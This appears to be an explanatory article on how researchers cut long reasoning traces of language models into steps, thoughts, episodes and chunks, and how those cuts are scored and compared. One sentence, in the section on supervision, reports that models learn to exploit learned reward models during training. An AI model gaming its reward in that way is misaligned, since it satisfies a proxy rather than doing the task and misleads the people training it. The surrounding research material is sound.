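# Dividing long reasoning traces into sentences, thoughts and episodes

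## What a long reasoning trace is and how it can be cut

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or a long chain of thought. People who study traces, grade them or train models on them usually have to cut them into pieces first, because a single judgment on several thousand words gives little idea of what went right or wrong.

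Researchers don't agree on where to cut a trace. They work with sentences, paragraphs, "thoughts", "episodes" and "chunks", and one method may produce ten pieces from a trace that another divides into three. A unit is any contiguous piece of a trace, whatever method produced it. A step is the unit that a particular study scores or counts, so "step" can mean one sentence in one paper and half a page of algebra in another.

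### How reasoning models came to write this way

A well-known early example is OpenAI's o1. In the model's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one was failing. In this form of training, the model makes many attempts, and rewards make the successful kinds more likely. OpenAI hid the raw trace and showed users a summary, so research on the structure of traces relies heavily on open models.

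The most influential of these came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct final answers and for enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags. The reward did not constrain the text between the tags. During training, the responses grew longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative solutions, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Because the reward did not require separate steps, the traces have no predefined boundaries, and anyone who divides them has to supply a rule for where to cut.

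These traces are also long. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) cut the output of three open models at line breaks and counted the resulting steps. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the average trace had between 95 and 117 steps, depending on the model. For the one model they ran on AIME problems, the average was 469. They also interrupted the models after every step and asked for the current best answer. In traces that ended correctly, the models could give the right answer, on average, within the first third of the steps. In much of what followed, they checked and restated the conclusion. Treating every step as a contribution to the answer therefore misrepresents this part of the trace.

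### Where the line-break step came from

Step scoring is older than reasoning models and was developed on much tidier texts. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied grade-school word problems and defined a reasoning trace as a sequence of steps separated by line breaks. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake in each solution, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, or a little over six per solution.

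The habit became standard with PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned the solution-writing model to put each step on its own line so that a program could easily find the steps. They intended this tuning to teach only the format, not new skills.

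Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model learns only from the final result. Their process reward model takes a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied these probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct. When the model used this score to pick the best of many candidate solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2% of a set of held-out test problems.

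Multiplying the step probabilities makes the score depend on the number of steps, which is harmless for a short solution but not for a long trace. If every step gets a probability of 0.99, a ten-step solution scores 0.90 and a 469-step trace scores less than 0.01. Multiplying is also questionable in principle, because a long trace can contain a wrong step that is later corrected and still reach the right answer.

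Researchers nevertheless carried the line-break rule over from short solutions to long traces, usually by cutting at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of published work cuts there. It notes that a blank line can fall inside a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a simple list of cases, and that some models hardly use blank lines at all. Its own rule accepts a blank line as a boundary only if it follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) adds that a trace's layout depends heavily on the layout of the text the model was tuned on, so the same rule can give coarse steps for one model and fine steps for another.

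Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, follow the convention of cutting at blank lines, citing Lightman and colleagues, but admit that few studies have explicitly tested such choices. In its defence, they suggest that the annotation of PRM800K shows that paragraph boundaries often coincide with the move from one subgoal to the next. The annotation cannot really show this, because the model that generated the solutions had learned to put its steps on separate lines, and the annotators graded those steps without being asked where a step should begin.

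Gwak and colleagues, who count sudden jumps in a model's uncertainty from one step to the next, also repeated their analysis with other ways of cutting traces into steps. With steps cut at blank lines, picking the smoothest of five traces usually gave better accuracy than picking the most uneven one. With fixed windows of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the two choices gave identical accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers regard this as consistent with their pattern, but it seems more likely that windows of this size leave too few steps for any jump to stand out, and that the measure therefore no longer works.

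### The units in use

A sentence is the smallest unit in common use. Punctuation marks its end, but a program that looks for full stops can make mistakes around formulas and decimal points. A paragraph is the text between two blank lines. In the traces that Belkhiter and colleagues cut at line breaks, a step averaged about 28 to 46 tokens, so a paragraph in a reasoning trace is often just a sentence or two.

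A thought is a stretch of a trace that pursues one approach. Researchers usually say a new thought begins at a reflection marker, a word or phrase that signals a check or a change of approach. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that R1 is reconsidering what it has written.

An episode is a period in which a solver does one kind of work, such as planning or verifying. The term comes from Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people solving mathematics problems. Studies of models often apply the label to single sentences. "Episode" has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to one complete run at a task.

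A chunk is a unit, cut by a language model, that is meant to hold one complete piece of reasoning. *StepWiser* (2025) requires each chunk to be a complete logical leap or a self-contained part of the solution, because splitting at blank lines often separates an explanation from its equation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) replaces all line breaks with spaces before a language model divides the text, so the original line breaks cannot influence where it cuts.

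A language model may alter a trace while dividing it into chunks. Wang and colleagues decided against chunking partly for this reason and partly because the cuts change from one run to the next. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) tries to prevent alterations with a prompt that requires the pieces, joined in order, to reproduce the original trace character for character. A program can check this, but a trace that passes may still be divided in odd places.

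### One trace, cut four ways

The following invented trace is for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both?"

1. I need the numbers from 1 to 99 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both.
2. I will count the multiples of each and then deal with the overlap.
3. There are 33 multiples of 3, since 3 × 33 = 99.
4. There are 19 multiples of 5, since 5 × 19 = 95.
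5. There are 6 multiples of 15, the last of which is 90.
6. So the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46.
7. Wait, the question excludes numbers divisible by both, and 46 still includes those 6.
8. They must go as well, which leaves 46 − 6 = 40.
9. Alternatively, 33 − 6 = 27 numbers are divisible by 3 only and 19 − 6 = 13 by 5 only, and 27 + 13 = 40.
10. Both methods agree, so the answer is 40.

Suppose blank lines follow sentences 2, 6 and 8. The error is in sentence 6, where the model counts the multiples of 15 once instead of leaving them out.

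| Cut | Number of units | Sentences in each unit | Where the error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | 10 | one each | unit 6, on its own |
| By paragraph | 4 | 1–2, 3–6, 7–8, 9–10 | unit 2, with three correct sentences |
| At reflection markers | 3 | 1–6, 7–8, 9–10 | unit 1, with five correct sentences |
| By episode | 6 | 1, 2, 3–6, 7, 8, 9–10 | unit 3, with three correct sentences |

The six episodes in the table are reading, planning, carrying out the plan, verifying, carrying out the correction, and verifying again. Another annotator could reasonably treat sentences 7 and 8 as a single act of verification and count five episodes. A language model asked to divide the trace into complete logical leaps might group sentences 6 to 8 as one attempt to combine the three counts. That chunk contains both the error and its repair, so it is hard to say whether a grader should mark it right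 or wrong.

The older labelling rules also give strange results here. Under the main PRM800K procedure, an annotator would stop at sentence 6 and never grade the correction. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, a label depends on whether all the steps so far are correct, so sentences 6 to 10 would all count as incorrect, even though the last three reach the right answer. Their definition of a major mistake includes any step that the solver would have to undo to succeed. Ignoring what follows such a step loses little in short solutions with little backtracking, but in this trace the model does undo the step, and the rule cannot give credit for that.

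### Rollouts, value and advantage

Researchers can use rollouts to score a unit without human labels. A rollout is a continuation that a model samples from a given point in a trace through to a final answer. If s is the text up to that point, its value V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s reaches a chosen answer, usually the correct one. Researchers estimate V(s) by sampling several rollouts and taking the fraction that reach that answer. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes two earlier systems, MathShepherd and MiPS, that produce step labels this way and so avoid the cost of human annotators.

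The advantage of a unit a is the change in value when that unit is added to the text before it:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value of the trace above is 0.80 after sentence 5, 0.60 after sentence 6, 0.95 after sentence 7 and 0.99 after sentence 8. Sentence 6 then has an advantage of −0.20, sentence 7 of +0.35 and sentence 8 of +0.04. Sentence 6 is false, but it lowers the value only moderately because the model often corrects the error later. Sentence 7, which begins with "Wait", has the largest advantage. If the three sentences form one chunk, its advantage is 0.99 − 0.80 = +0.19, and the error no longer shows in the score.

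A value is always specific to one model. It can stay high after a false statement if that model usually recovers, and it doesn't change after a statement that is true but useless. A process reward model trained on labels from rollouts therefore learns something different from one trained on human judgements of correctness.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. With 100 rollouts at each point, the estimate of −0.20 for sentence 6 would have a standard error of about 0.06, and a trace of 469 steps would need 46,900 rollouts. *StepWiser* gives the compute needed for labelling as one reason to prefer fewer and larger units.

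"Advantage" has a second meaning in this literature. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as a score for an entire output, calculated by subtracting the average reward of a group of outputs to the same question from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Calculating this score doesn't require dividing the trace, and the score can't distinguish one sentence from another.

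### Description and supervision

People cut traces for two purposes, which place different requirements on the units. The first is to describe the trace, for example by measuring how much of it goes into planning or whether checking comes early or late. The cutting can be slow, and a person can correct it by hand, but different annotators must apply the categories in the same way, or the study's percentages mean little. Researchers usually measure this agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance.

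Belkhiter and colleagues let a language model name the types of step freely, and it produced 162 different labels for the steps of one model and 179 for those of another. They merged these by hand into 13 categories, including "verification" and "exploration". Sentence 9 of the invented trace could fit either of these two because it confirms the result by trying another method.

The other purpose is supervision, which uses the units to train the model. A program has to place the boundaries because there are far too many traces for people to read, and each unit needs a score that improves the model. The units do not have to make sense to a person. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the text into steps of roughly equal token count and rewards a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the highest level reached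 so far. A boundary may fall in the middle of an argument, which would ruin a description of the trace, but the reward can still be calculated.

Another solution is to make the model write the boundaries itself, much as Lightman and colleagues did. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an explicit heading for every step and gives no process reward to a trace with malformed headings. Steps can also be scored automatically, with some loss of accuracy. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of software testing, labels each step by comparing its rollout score with that of the text before it. When the researchers checked 450 step labels by hand, they changed 46, or about 10%.

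Cutting a trace into clean steps does not guarantee a useful training signal. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that cut traces at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit tags, and scored the steps using a language model as judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of the combinations tried gave a meaningful learning signal at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the scoring, because plausible rewards for linear algebra differed substantially from those for logical inference. DeepSeek had already avoided the problem by training R1-Zero without a learned reward model for outcomes or steps, after finding that models learn to exploit such reward models during large-scale training.

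## Do different methods cut a trace in the same places?

Different methods often cut the same trace in different places, and even a small change to one method can move many of the boundaries. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a segmenter (a program that divides a trace into units) that starts a new unit at certain words. When the researchers replaced their list of words with one from an earlier study, the segmenter divided the same traces into an average of 33.5 units instead of 22.5. Few studies compare segmenters boundary by boundary, so most of what researchers know about the differences comes from looking at how each one works and where it fails.

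### Rules based on layout and wording

The blank-line rule is fast and always gives the same cuts, but they can fall inside a function or a derivation. If a trace has only single line breaks, the rule leaves it as one unit.

Wang and colleagues avoid many of these splits by requiring sentence-ending punctuation before the blank line. Lines of code seldom end that way, so a function with a blank line inside it usually stays whole. An equation that follows a colon also stays with the sentence that introduces it. But some units become too long, because a paragraph that ends in a displayed formula with no full stop runs into the next paragraph, even when the model has moved to a new approach. The rule also doesn't help with single line breaks.

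Wang and colleagues treat their rule as a stopgap and would prefer a model built for segmentation. They kept each benchmark's own step boundaries to compare their verdicts with the human labels, so their benchmark scores don't test the rule.

Other methods split a trace by wording instead of layout. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) uses a fixed list of words and phrases that often signal a correction, a new stage or an alternative. Each marker is kept as the start of a new piece, so joining the pieces reproduces the original text exactly. A trace with no markers stays in one piece. The weakness of any such list is that models also use these words routinely, without signaling a shift. For example, "so" can introduce a conclusion or just the next line of arithmetic.

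Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, add a second rule to limit needless cuts. Their parser, part of a system called CoT2Graph, first looks for markers such as "wait", "so", "however", "therefore" and "let me verify". It then merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters with the one that follows. They point out that a short passage containing both "first" and "so" can be a single argument, and they would rather miss some boundaries than break up a coherent step. They made a separate list of markers for each model, partly by reading traces and partly by having GPT-5 Mini extract keywords, and they warn that the markers and length threshold may need tuning for other models and datasets.

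The merging rule can join passages that a grader would want to keep apart. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the false conclusion in sentence 6 begins with "So" and the correction in sentence 7 begins with "Wait". Both words are on the parser's list, so it first cuts before and after sentence 6. But sentence 6 has only 34 characters, so the parser then merges it with the text that follows, putting the error and its correction in the same unit.

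### Segmenters that use a model

A language model can, in principle, judge from the meaning where one step ends and the next begins. The most direct approach is to have the model copy out the trace in pieces that, when joined, must reproduce it exactly. *Apriel-Reasoner* does this with GPT-5.4, using a prompt that instructs the model not to stop at the first final answer and lets it decide how large a step should be.

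A segmenter that copies the trace has to generate at least as many tokens as the trace contains. Apriel-Base, one of the two models in the analysis, averaged about 16,600 output tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME. If GPT-5.4 can't cover the whole trace, the prompt allows it to return only the beginning. The pieces then don't join back into the full trace, and any analysis that uses them will miss the end.

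Leaving the step size open also makes the results harder to interpret. ServiceNow researchers found that training Apriel-Reasoner with reinforcement learning left the number of steps per trace about the same but reduced the tokens per step by about 35% on correct answers. They concluded that the trained model expresses each step more concisely. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 would produce the same pattern if it tended to divide any trace into a similar number of pieces, whatever its length. Repeating the count with a fixed rule for step size would help separate the two explanations.

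Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, avoid altered text by never asking the model to copy anything. Their method works as follows:

1. A program splits the trace into fragments at every line break, and at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space.
2. After each fragment, the model reads the text so far and generates a single token.
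3. If that token opens a step marker, the program ends the current step there. Otherwise it adds the next fragment to the current step.

The program assembles each step from the original fragments, so joining the steps always reproduces the trace exactly. The method also takes little compute, since each decision is one token. However, the model can't cut inside a fragment. Under the prompt, the model must insert a marker whenever it is unsure, which tends to make steps short, but it must keep a whole block of code as one step.

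Aichberger and colleagues used the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a long-trace reasoning model. To save work, their program stops splitting after ten steps and treats the rest as the final step. With the same limit, almost all of a 469-step AIME trace would fall into one unit.

*Language Matters* (2025) uses a smaller model for the same kind of decision. GPT-4o first divided existing traces into steps. The researchers then trained ModernBERT, a compact model suited to classifying text, to predict whether a new step begins at each possible boundary. The trained model is close to the specialised one that Wang and colleagues would like, but it learns GPT-4o's cuts, including any bad ones.

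Some boundaries fall inside sentences. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) start with one unit per sentence, then split any sentence whose clauses do different jobs. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan to verify it. They had a language model divide 1,260 traces this way, using definitions and examples of where to cut and where not to. The model labelled the units in a separate stage.

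Before settling on their parser, Banfi and colleagues tried dividing traces by similarity of meaning, which might avoid both word lists and prompts. They turned sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together, and tested several ways of grouping them. The embeddings often reflected sentence length and common connecting words more than the reasoning, and none of the methods gave boundaries stable enough for their analysis.

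### Cutting where a score or label changes

*RT-SEG* is a software toolkit that offers several segmenters and ways to combine their results. Text Technology Lab's *RTPRMBase (PRM-based segmentation via step reward shifts)* documents one of the segmenters, which uses a process reward model on the idea that the model's score should shift at the border between two steps.

The program first splits the trace into sentences or clauses, and the reward model scores each one. At each possible boundary, the program compares the average score of the four units before with the average of the four after. It cuts where the two averages differ by more than a threshold.

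By default, the threshold is the 60th percentile of the differences within the trace. About 40% of the positions will therefore exceed it in almost any trace, so a trace with steady scores gets roughly as many cuts as one with large swings. (An adjustment near the start of the trace changes this slightly.)

Averaging also blurs the location of a shift. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 at a single sentence and is otherwise constant, the difference is non-zero at seven positions in a row, so the program can make several cuts around one event. It can also miss a real boundary, since a correct plan followed by a correct calculation may get high scores throughout. The documentation doesn't report how well the cuts match human ones.

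Text Technology Lab's *RTZeroShotSeqClassification (Zero-shot schema labeling + segmentation)* describes another segmenter in the toolkit, which labels each sentence or clause by its role in the reasoning and merges neighbours with the same label. The resulting boundaries are easy to explain but only as reliable as the labels, so one wrong label in the middle of a long calculation can split a single unit into three.

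### A parser checked against GPT-5 Mini

Banfi and colleagues compared two segmenters by judging their parser's units against GPT-5 Mini's division of the same 545 traces. A 7-billion-parameter model had written the traces for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The parser produced 62.1 units per trace on average.

Of the parser's units, 91.5% matched, 8.4% were undersplit (GPT-5 Mini would have divided them further), and fewer than 0.1% were oversplit. In 86.7% of the traces, at most one unit in ten was wrong. Nearly all the errors were undersplits, as one would expect from a parser that merges short fragments.

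These percentages describe the parser's units and don't directly show how many boundaries it missed. An undersplit rate of 8.4% means about five undersplit units per trace. The published figures are consistent with the parser finding about 92% of GPT-5 Mini's boundaries, if each of those units is missing one, or only about 80%, if each is missing three.

GPT-5 Mini is also not a fully independent judge, because it helped choose the parser's markers and may favour cuts at those words. A comparison with boundaries drawn by people would be stronger evidence. Banfi and colleagues did not test the parser on coding tasks. They say it remains reliable on MATH500 because the models surround their derivations with prose that contains the same markers, but they support this with an example rather than a count.

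### How to compare two segmentations

Suppose a reference segmentation cuts a ten-sentence trace after sentences 4 and 7, and another segmentation cuts it after sentences 4 and 8. They share the first boundary, and their second boundaries are one sentence apart.

One way to compare them is to count exact matches. Precision is the share of the rival's cuts that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's cuts that the rival found. Both are 1/2 here. The F1 score combines them:

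F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

This measure gives no credit for a near miss. The rival would get the same score if its second cut came after sentence 1 instead of sentence 8.

WindowDiff, a measure from research on dividing documents into topics, penalizes near misses less. It slides a window along the text and checks whether both segmentations have the same number of cuts inside it. The score is the share of windows in which the numbers differ, so 0 is perfect. The window is usually about half the average length of a reference unit, which rounds to 2 here.

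Ten sentences and a window of 2 give eight windows. The first covers the possible cuts after sentences 1 and 2, the second covers those after 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The number of cuts differs in only two windows. In the window covering cuts after 6 and 7, the reference has one cut and the rival has none. In the window covering cuts after 8 and 9, the rival has one and the reference has none. WindowDiff is therefore 2/8 = 0.25.

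The table adds three other rivals to show how the measures behave.

| Rival's cuts | F1 (higher is better) | WindowDiff (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| After every sentence | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Of the segmenters in the last two rows, the one that cuts everywhere scores better on F1, because it finds both true boundaries. It scores worse on WindowDiff than the one that never cuts, because most windows contain no more than one true boundary and the extra cuts make every count wrong. A study that reports only one of these scores can therefore make a very fine or very coarse segmenter look better than it is.

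A third measure, kappa, corrects raw agreement for chance. The reference and the first rival make the same decision at seven of the nine places where a cut could go, so their raw agreement is 78%. But most places have no cut in either version, so two segmenters that each placed two cuts at random would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.36.

The best measure depends on how a researcher will use the units. A boundary that is off by one sentence has little effect on an estimate of how much of a trace consists of checking, but if each unit gets a score, it can move an error from one unit to its neighbour.

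These comparisons also require both segmentations to refer to the same text. The segmenters in RT-SEG give the start and end of each unit as character positions, so cuts inside sentences can be compared with cuts between paragraphs. If a language model changes the wording while copying the trace, the positions no longer line up and someone has to match the texts first.

### How far people agree

Many agreement figures for human annotators cover labels rather than boundaries, which makes it harder to use human cuts as the reference. For ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark up 31 traces and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.89 for the labels on the units and 0.92 for the links between them.

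All the annotators worked from the same segmentation, which one of the researchers had made by hand. The figures are therefore evidence that people can agree on a unit's role once its boundaries are set, but not that they would set the same boundaries. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a unit counted as reasoning or as something else. For example, one labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula as reasoning, and another labelled it as planning. If a segmenter cuts wherever the label changes, a disagreement like this would also change where it cuts.

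Agreement on labels can be much lower. Reasoning Denoiser reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 for its step labels, while an October 2026 study of everyday reasoning reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, which rose to 0.48 after relabelling. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and Fleiss' kappa can handle more, but both correct for chance in much the same way, so the choice of statistic probably explains little of the gap. Differences in the texts, the labels and the instructions to annotators more likely explain it.

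How often annotators use each label also affects kappa. Suppose two annotators agree on 85% of steps. If there are two labels and both annotators use them equally often, they would agree on 50% of steps by chance, so kappa is 0.70. If both use one label for 80% of steps, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.53. They still agree on 85% of steps, but more of that agreement could be due to chance.

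An increase in kappa after relabelling is also ambiguous, because it can come from clearer definitions or from a discussion in which annotators learn each other's preferences. Only clearer definitions would help a new annotator who wasn't part of the discussion. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating agreement from the annotators' separate work, before they met to settle their differences.

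### Repeatable cuts and cuts that matter

High agreement on boundaries means that another person, or another run of the same program, would produce nearly the same units. Researchers need this agreement to compare the number or length of steps across models. But it isn't enough to make a unit meaningful, since the blank-line rule produces the same units on every run and still splits equations.

A researcher can also test whether a result holds when the trace is cut differently. Gwak and colleagues say their method doesn't depend on finding the best segmentation, although the effect they report disappeared with windows of 2,048 tokens. This kind of test can show which units a finding depends on, but it doesn't measure whether different methods place boundaries in the same places.

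Units that look sensible to a reader don't always work best in training. The original rules in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* were meant to avoid cutting the text into overly small pieces. Yet using the word list that gave 33.5 units per trace to choose which parts to train on led to higher accuracy and shorter outputs. The paper suggests that finer cuts helped pick out the important parts because strong models had written these traces with little filler.

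Annotators see only the text of a trace, so their agreement can't establish that a boundary matters in the model's computation. Lee and colleagues found that the links people recognised between steps did not match the causal dependencies measured inside a model. To find out whether a unit affects the answer, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing or replacing the unit and letting the model continue.

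## Episodes borrowed from studies of human problem solving

Researchers can label the parts of a trace with categories from Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education. He recorded students thinking aloud while they worked on unfamiliar problems, then divided each recording into episodes. His book *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985) lists six kinds of episode: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. Monitor, a later addition, covers moments when solvers comment on their own progress.

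### Why the decisions between episodes mattered

The slides *Learning to Think Mathematically* include one of Schoenfeld's examples, in which two students had to find the largest triangle that fits in a circle. They guessed that it should be equilateral and began to compute its area. Twenty minutes later Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, and they couldn't say.

SERC, an education resource site at Carleton College, reports that Schoenfeld collected more than a hundred videotapes of students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. Students seldom behave this way on routine exercises, where they can tell from the setting which technique to use.

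The two students knew how to compute an area but never asked whether the computation was worth doing. Schoenfeld (1981), in *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving*, called such choices "managerial" or "executive" and studied how they affect success and failure. These choices tend to fall between episodes, for example when a solver has finished reading and can either make a plan or start calculating. Dividing a recording into episodes makes these points easy to find.

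Schoenfeld later called this skill control. TECFA's *Mathematical Problem Solving (A. Schoenfeld)*, a summary of the 1985 book, lists it alongside mathematical knowledge, problem-solving strategies and beliefs about the subject. Control includes choosing which approaches to explore or abandon and how much effort to give each one (DeFranco, 1996).

### A first set of labelled traces

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Schoenfeld's categories to DeepSeek-R1 in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. They preferred these categories to George Pólya's better-known four phases because Pólya wrote his to advise solvers, not to classify their behaviour. They collected R1's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. People labelled 38 of these responses by hand, a total of 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

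The researchers gave each sentence one of the seven labels and labeled each paragraph General, Explore or Verify. They used two levels because a model often plans or calculates during a longer check. For example, a sentence labeled Plan can be part of a paragraph labeled Verify.

Two of the researchers tested a first guidebook on five responses each and revised it, and three trained annotators labelled the rest. Training continued until their agreement reached "a certain level", which the main text doesn't specify. Without that figure, it is hard to judge the automatic annotators, because a label that differs from the human one may be one that another person would also have chosen.

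GPT-4.1 did best of the three language models tested. With the guidebook and some labelled examples, it matched the human label on 68.1% of sentences and 75.7% of paragraphs, compared with 59.5% and 44.4% without either.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report a much higher accuracy for GPT-4.1, 80.5% with a kappa of 0.76, on a test set of 30% of the sentences. They don't explain the difference. If they drew the test sentences at random, chance would rarely move the accuracy by more than about three points. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the other 70%, reached 73.2% with a kappa of 0.67.

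GPT-4.1 also overused the Verify label, applying it to about 28% of the test sentences, whereas people applied it to about 20%. People had labelled most of the extra sentences Analyze or Implement. A study that relied on GPT-4.1's labels would overstate how much R1 checks its work.

The human labels also show how often one kind of sentence follows another. For example, 40% of Plan sentences were followed by an Implement sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues say such figures align strongly with human behaviour, but they give no matching figures for people. Their definitions also make this result more likely, since a Plan sentence announces the next step and an Implement sentence carries out a plan. SAT questions are probably closer to routine exercises than to the unfamiliar problems Schoenfeld studied.

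### ThinkARM: fifteen models on harder problems

In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the method with a system called ThinkARM. They gave 100 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, to 15 models and labelled all 410,991 sentences in the responses. Seven were open reasoning models with visible traces, and five were models that answer directly. The other three were proprietary reasoning models with hidden traces, so the researchers could label only their answers.

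They dropped the paragraph labels, which made it easier to compare models on a large scale, and added an eighth sentence label, Answer. It covers any sentence that states an answer to the whole problem, even if the model later changes that answer. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, sentences 6 and 10 could both be labeled Answer.

A program first splits each response into sentences. A language model then labels the sentences in batches, using the guidebook, the problem and the earlier text with its labels, and gives a reason for each label. To choose the model, the researchers labelled responses to nine of the problems by hand and compared four language models' labels with their own. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 86.33%, with a kappa of 0.83. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 86.10% and the same kappa, and two Gemini models scored lower.

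The paper reports 7,067 sentences in this hand-labelled set, but its error tables add up to 7,799. The accuracy figures are consistent with 7,067 sentences from reasoning models plus 732 from models that answer directly.

These tables also show that two annotators can have nearly the same accuracy and still give different pictures of a trace:

| Label | Sentences labelled by people | By GPT-5 | By GPT-4.1 |
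|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 |
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 521 |

GPT-5 labels sentences as verification 46% more often than GPT-4.1 does on the same text. It also uses the Analyze label about a fifth less often than people do, mostly because it labels some of those sentences Implement. Li, Fan and colleagues consider the labels reliable enough for their analysis because GPT-5's two most common confusions affect only about 4% of sentences. Their reasoning holds for large differences between models, but a gap of two or three percentage points could easily come from the annotator.

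They also found that sentences with different labels use different vocabulary, which they take as a sign that the labels capture real differences in behaviour. For example, Explore sentences often contain "maybe". But the guidebook lists "Maybe we can try..." as a typical sign of Explore, so this result partly reflects GPT-5's instructions.

### How models divide their tokens

The next table gives the percentage of tokens under each label for DeepSeek-R1, for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, and for the visible answers of o3-mini. The figures for the open reasoning models include both the trace and the final answer.

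| Label | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | o3-mini, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 3.5 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Analyze | 30.8 | 25.6 | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Plan | 5.7 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Implement | 36.4 | 36.9 | 65.8 | 35.3 |
| Explore | 9.2 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Verify | 10.2 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Answer | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| Monitor | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
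| Average tokens per response | 9,250 | 12,931 | 2,649 | 1,027 |

Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because the same model generated both sets of responses. With reasoning off, about two-thirds of its tokens are Implement and hardly any are Explore. With reasoning on, Implement falls to 37% of tokens, although its count rises from 1,742 to 4,767. Explore grows from 26 tokens per response to 1,495.

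Explore separates the models best, taking 9% to 14% of the tokens in the seven open reasoning models and less than 3% in the five models that answer directly. Li, Fan and colleagues also say that the direct-answer models spend most of their tokens on Implement, but only three of the five do; GPT-4o, for example, spends 41%.

Labelling can support a result like this well, because the difference in Explore is too large to come from GPT-5's errors and appears in every model of both groups. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs also have profiles similar to R1's, even one with 1.5 billion parameters.

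A model's profile still depends on the problems it is solving. The researchers repeated the analysis with four models on 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode spent 56% of its tokens on Verify, up from 11% on the olympiad problems, while R1 went from 10% to 8%. A model's share of Verify on one benchmark therefore does not reliably show how much it checks in general.

### Three phases over time

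Li, Fan and colleagues also looked at when each label occurs. They divided every response into 25 equal parts and worked out how the tokens of each label spread across them. They describe three phases:

1. At the start, Read is common but soon drops away, while Analyze, Plan and Explore decline more slowly.
2. Implement peaks in the middle.
3. Towards the end, Verify becomes more common, Monitor returns after an early peak, and Answer rises sharply.

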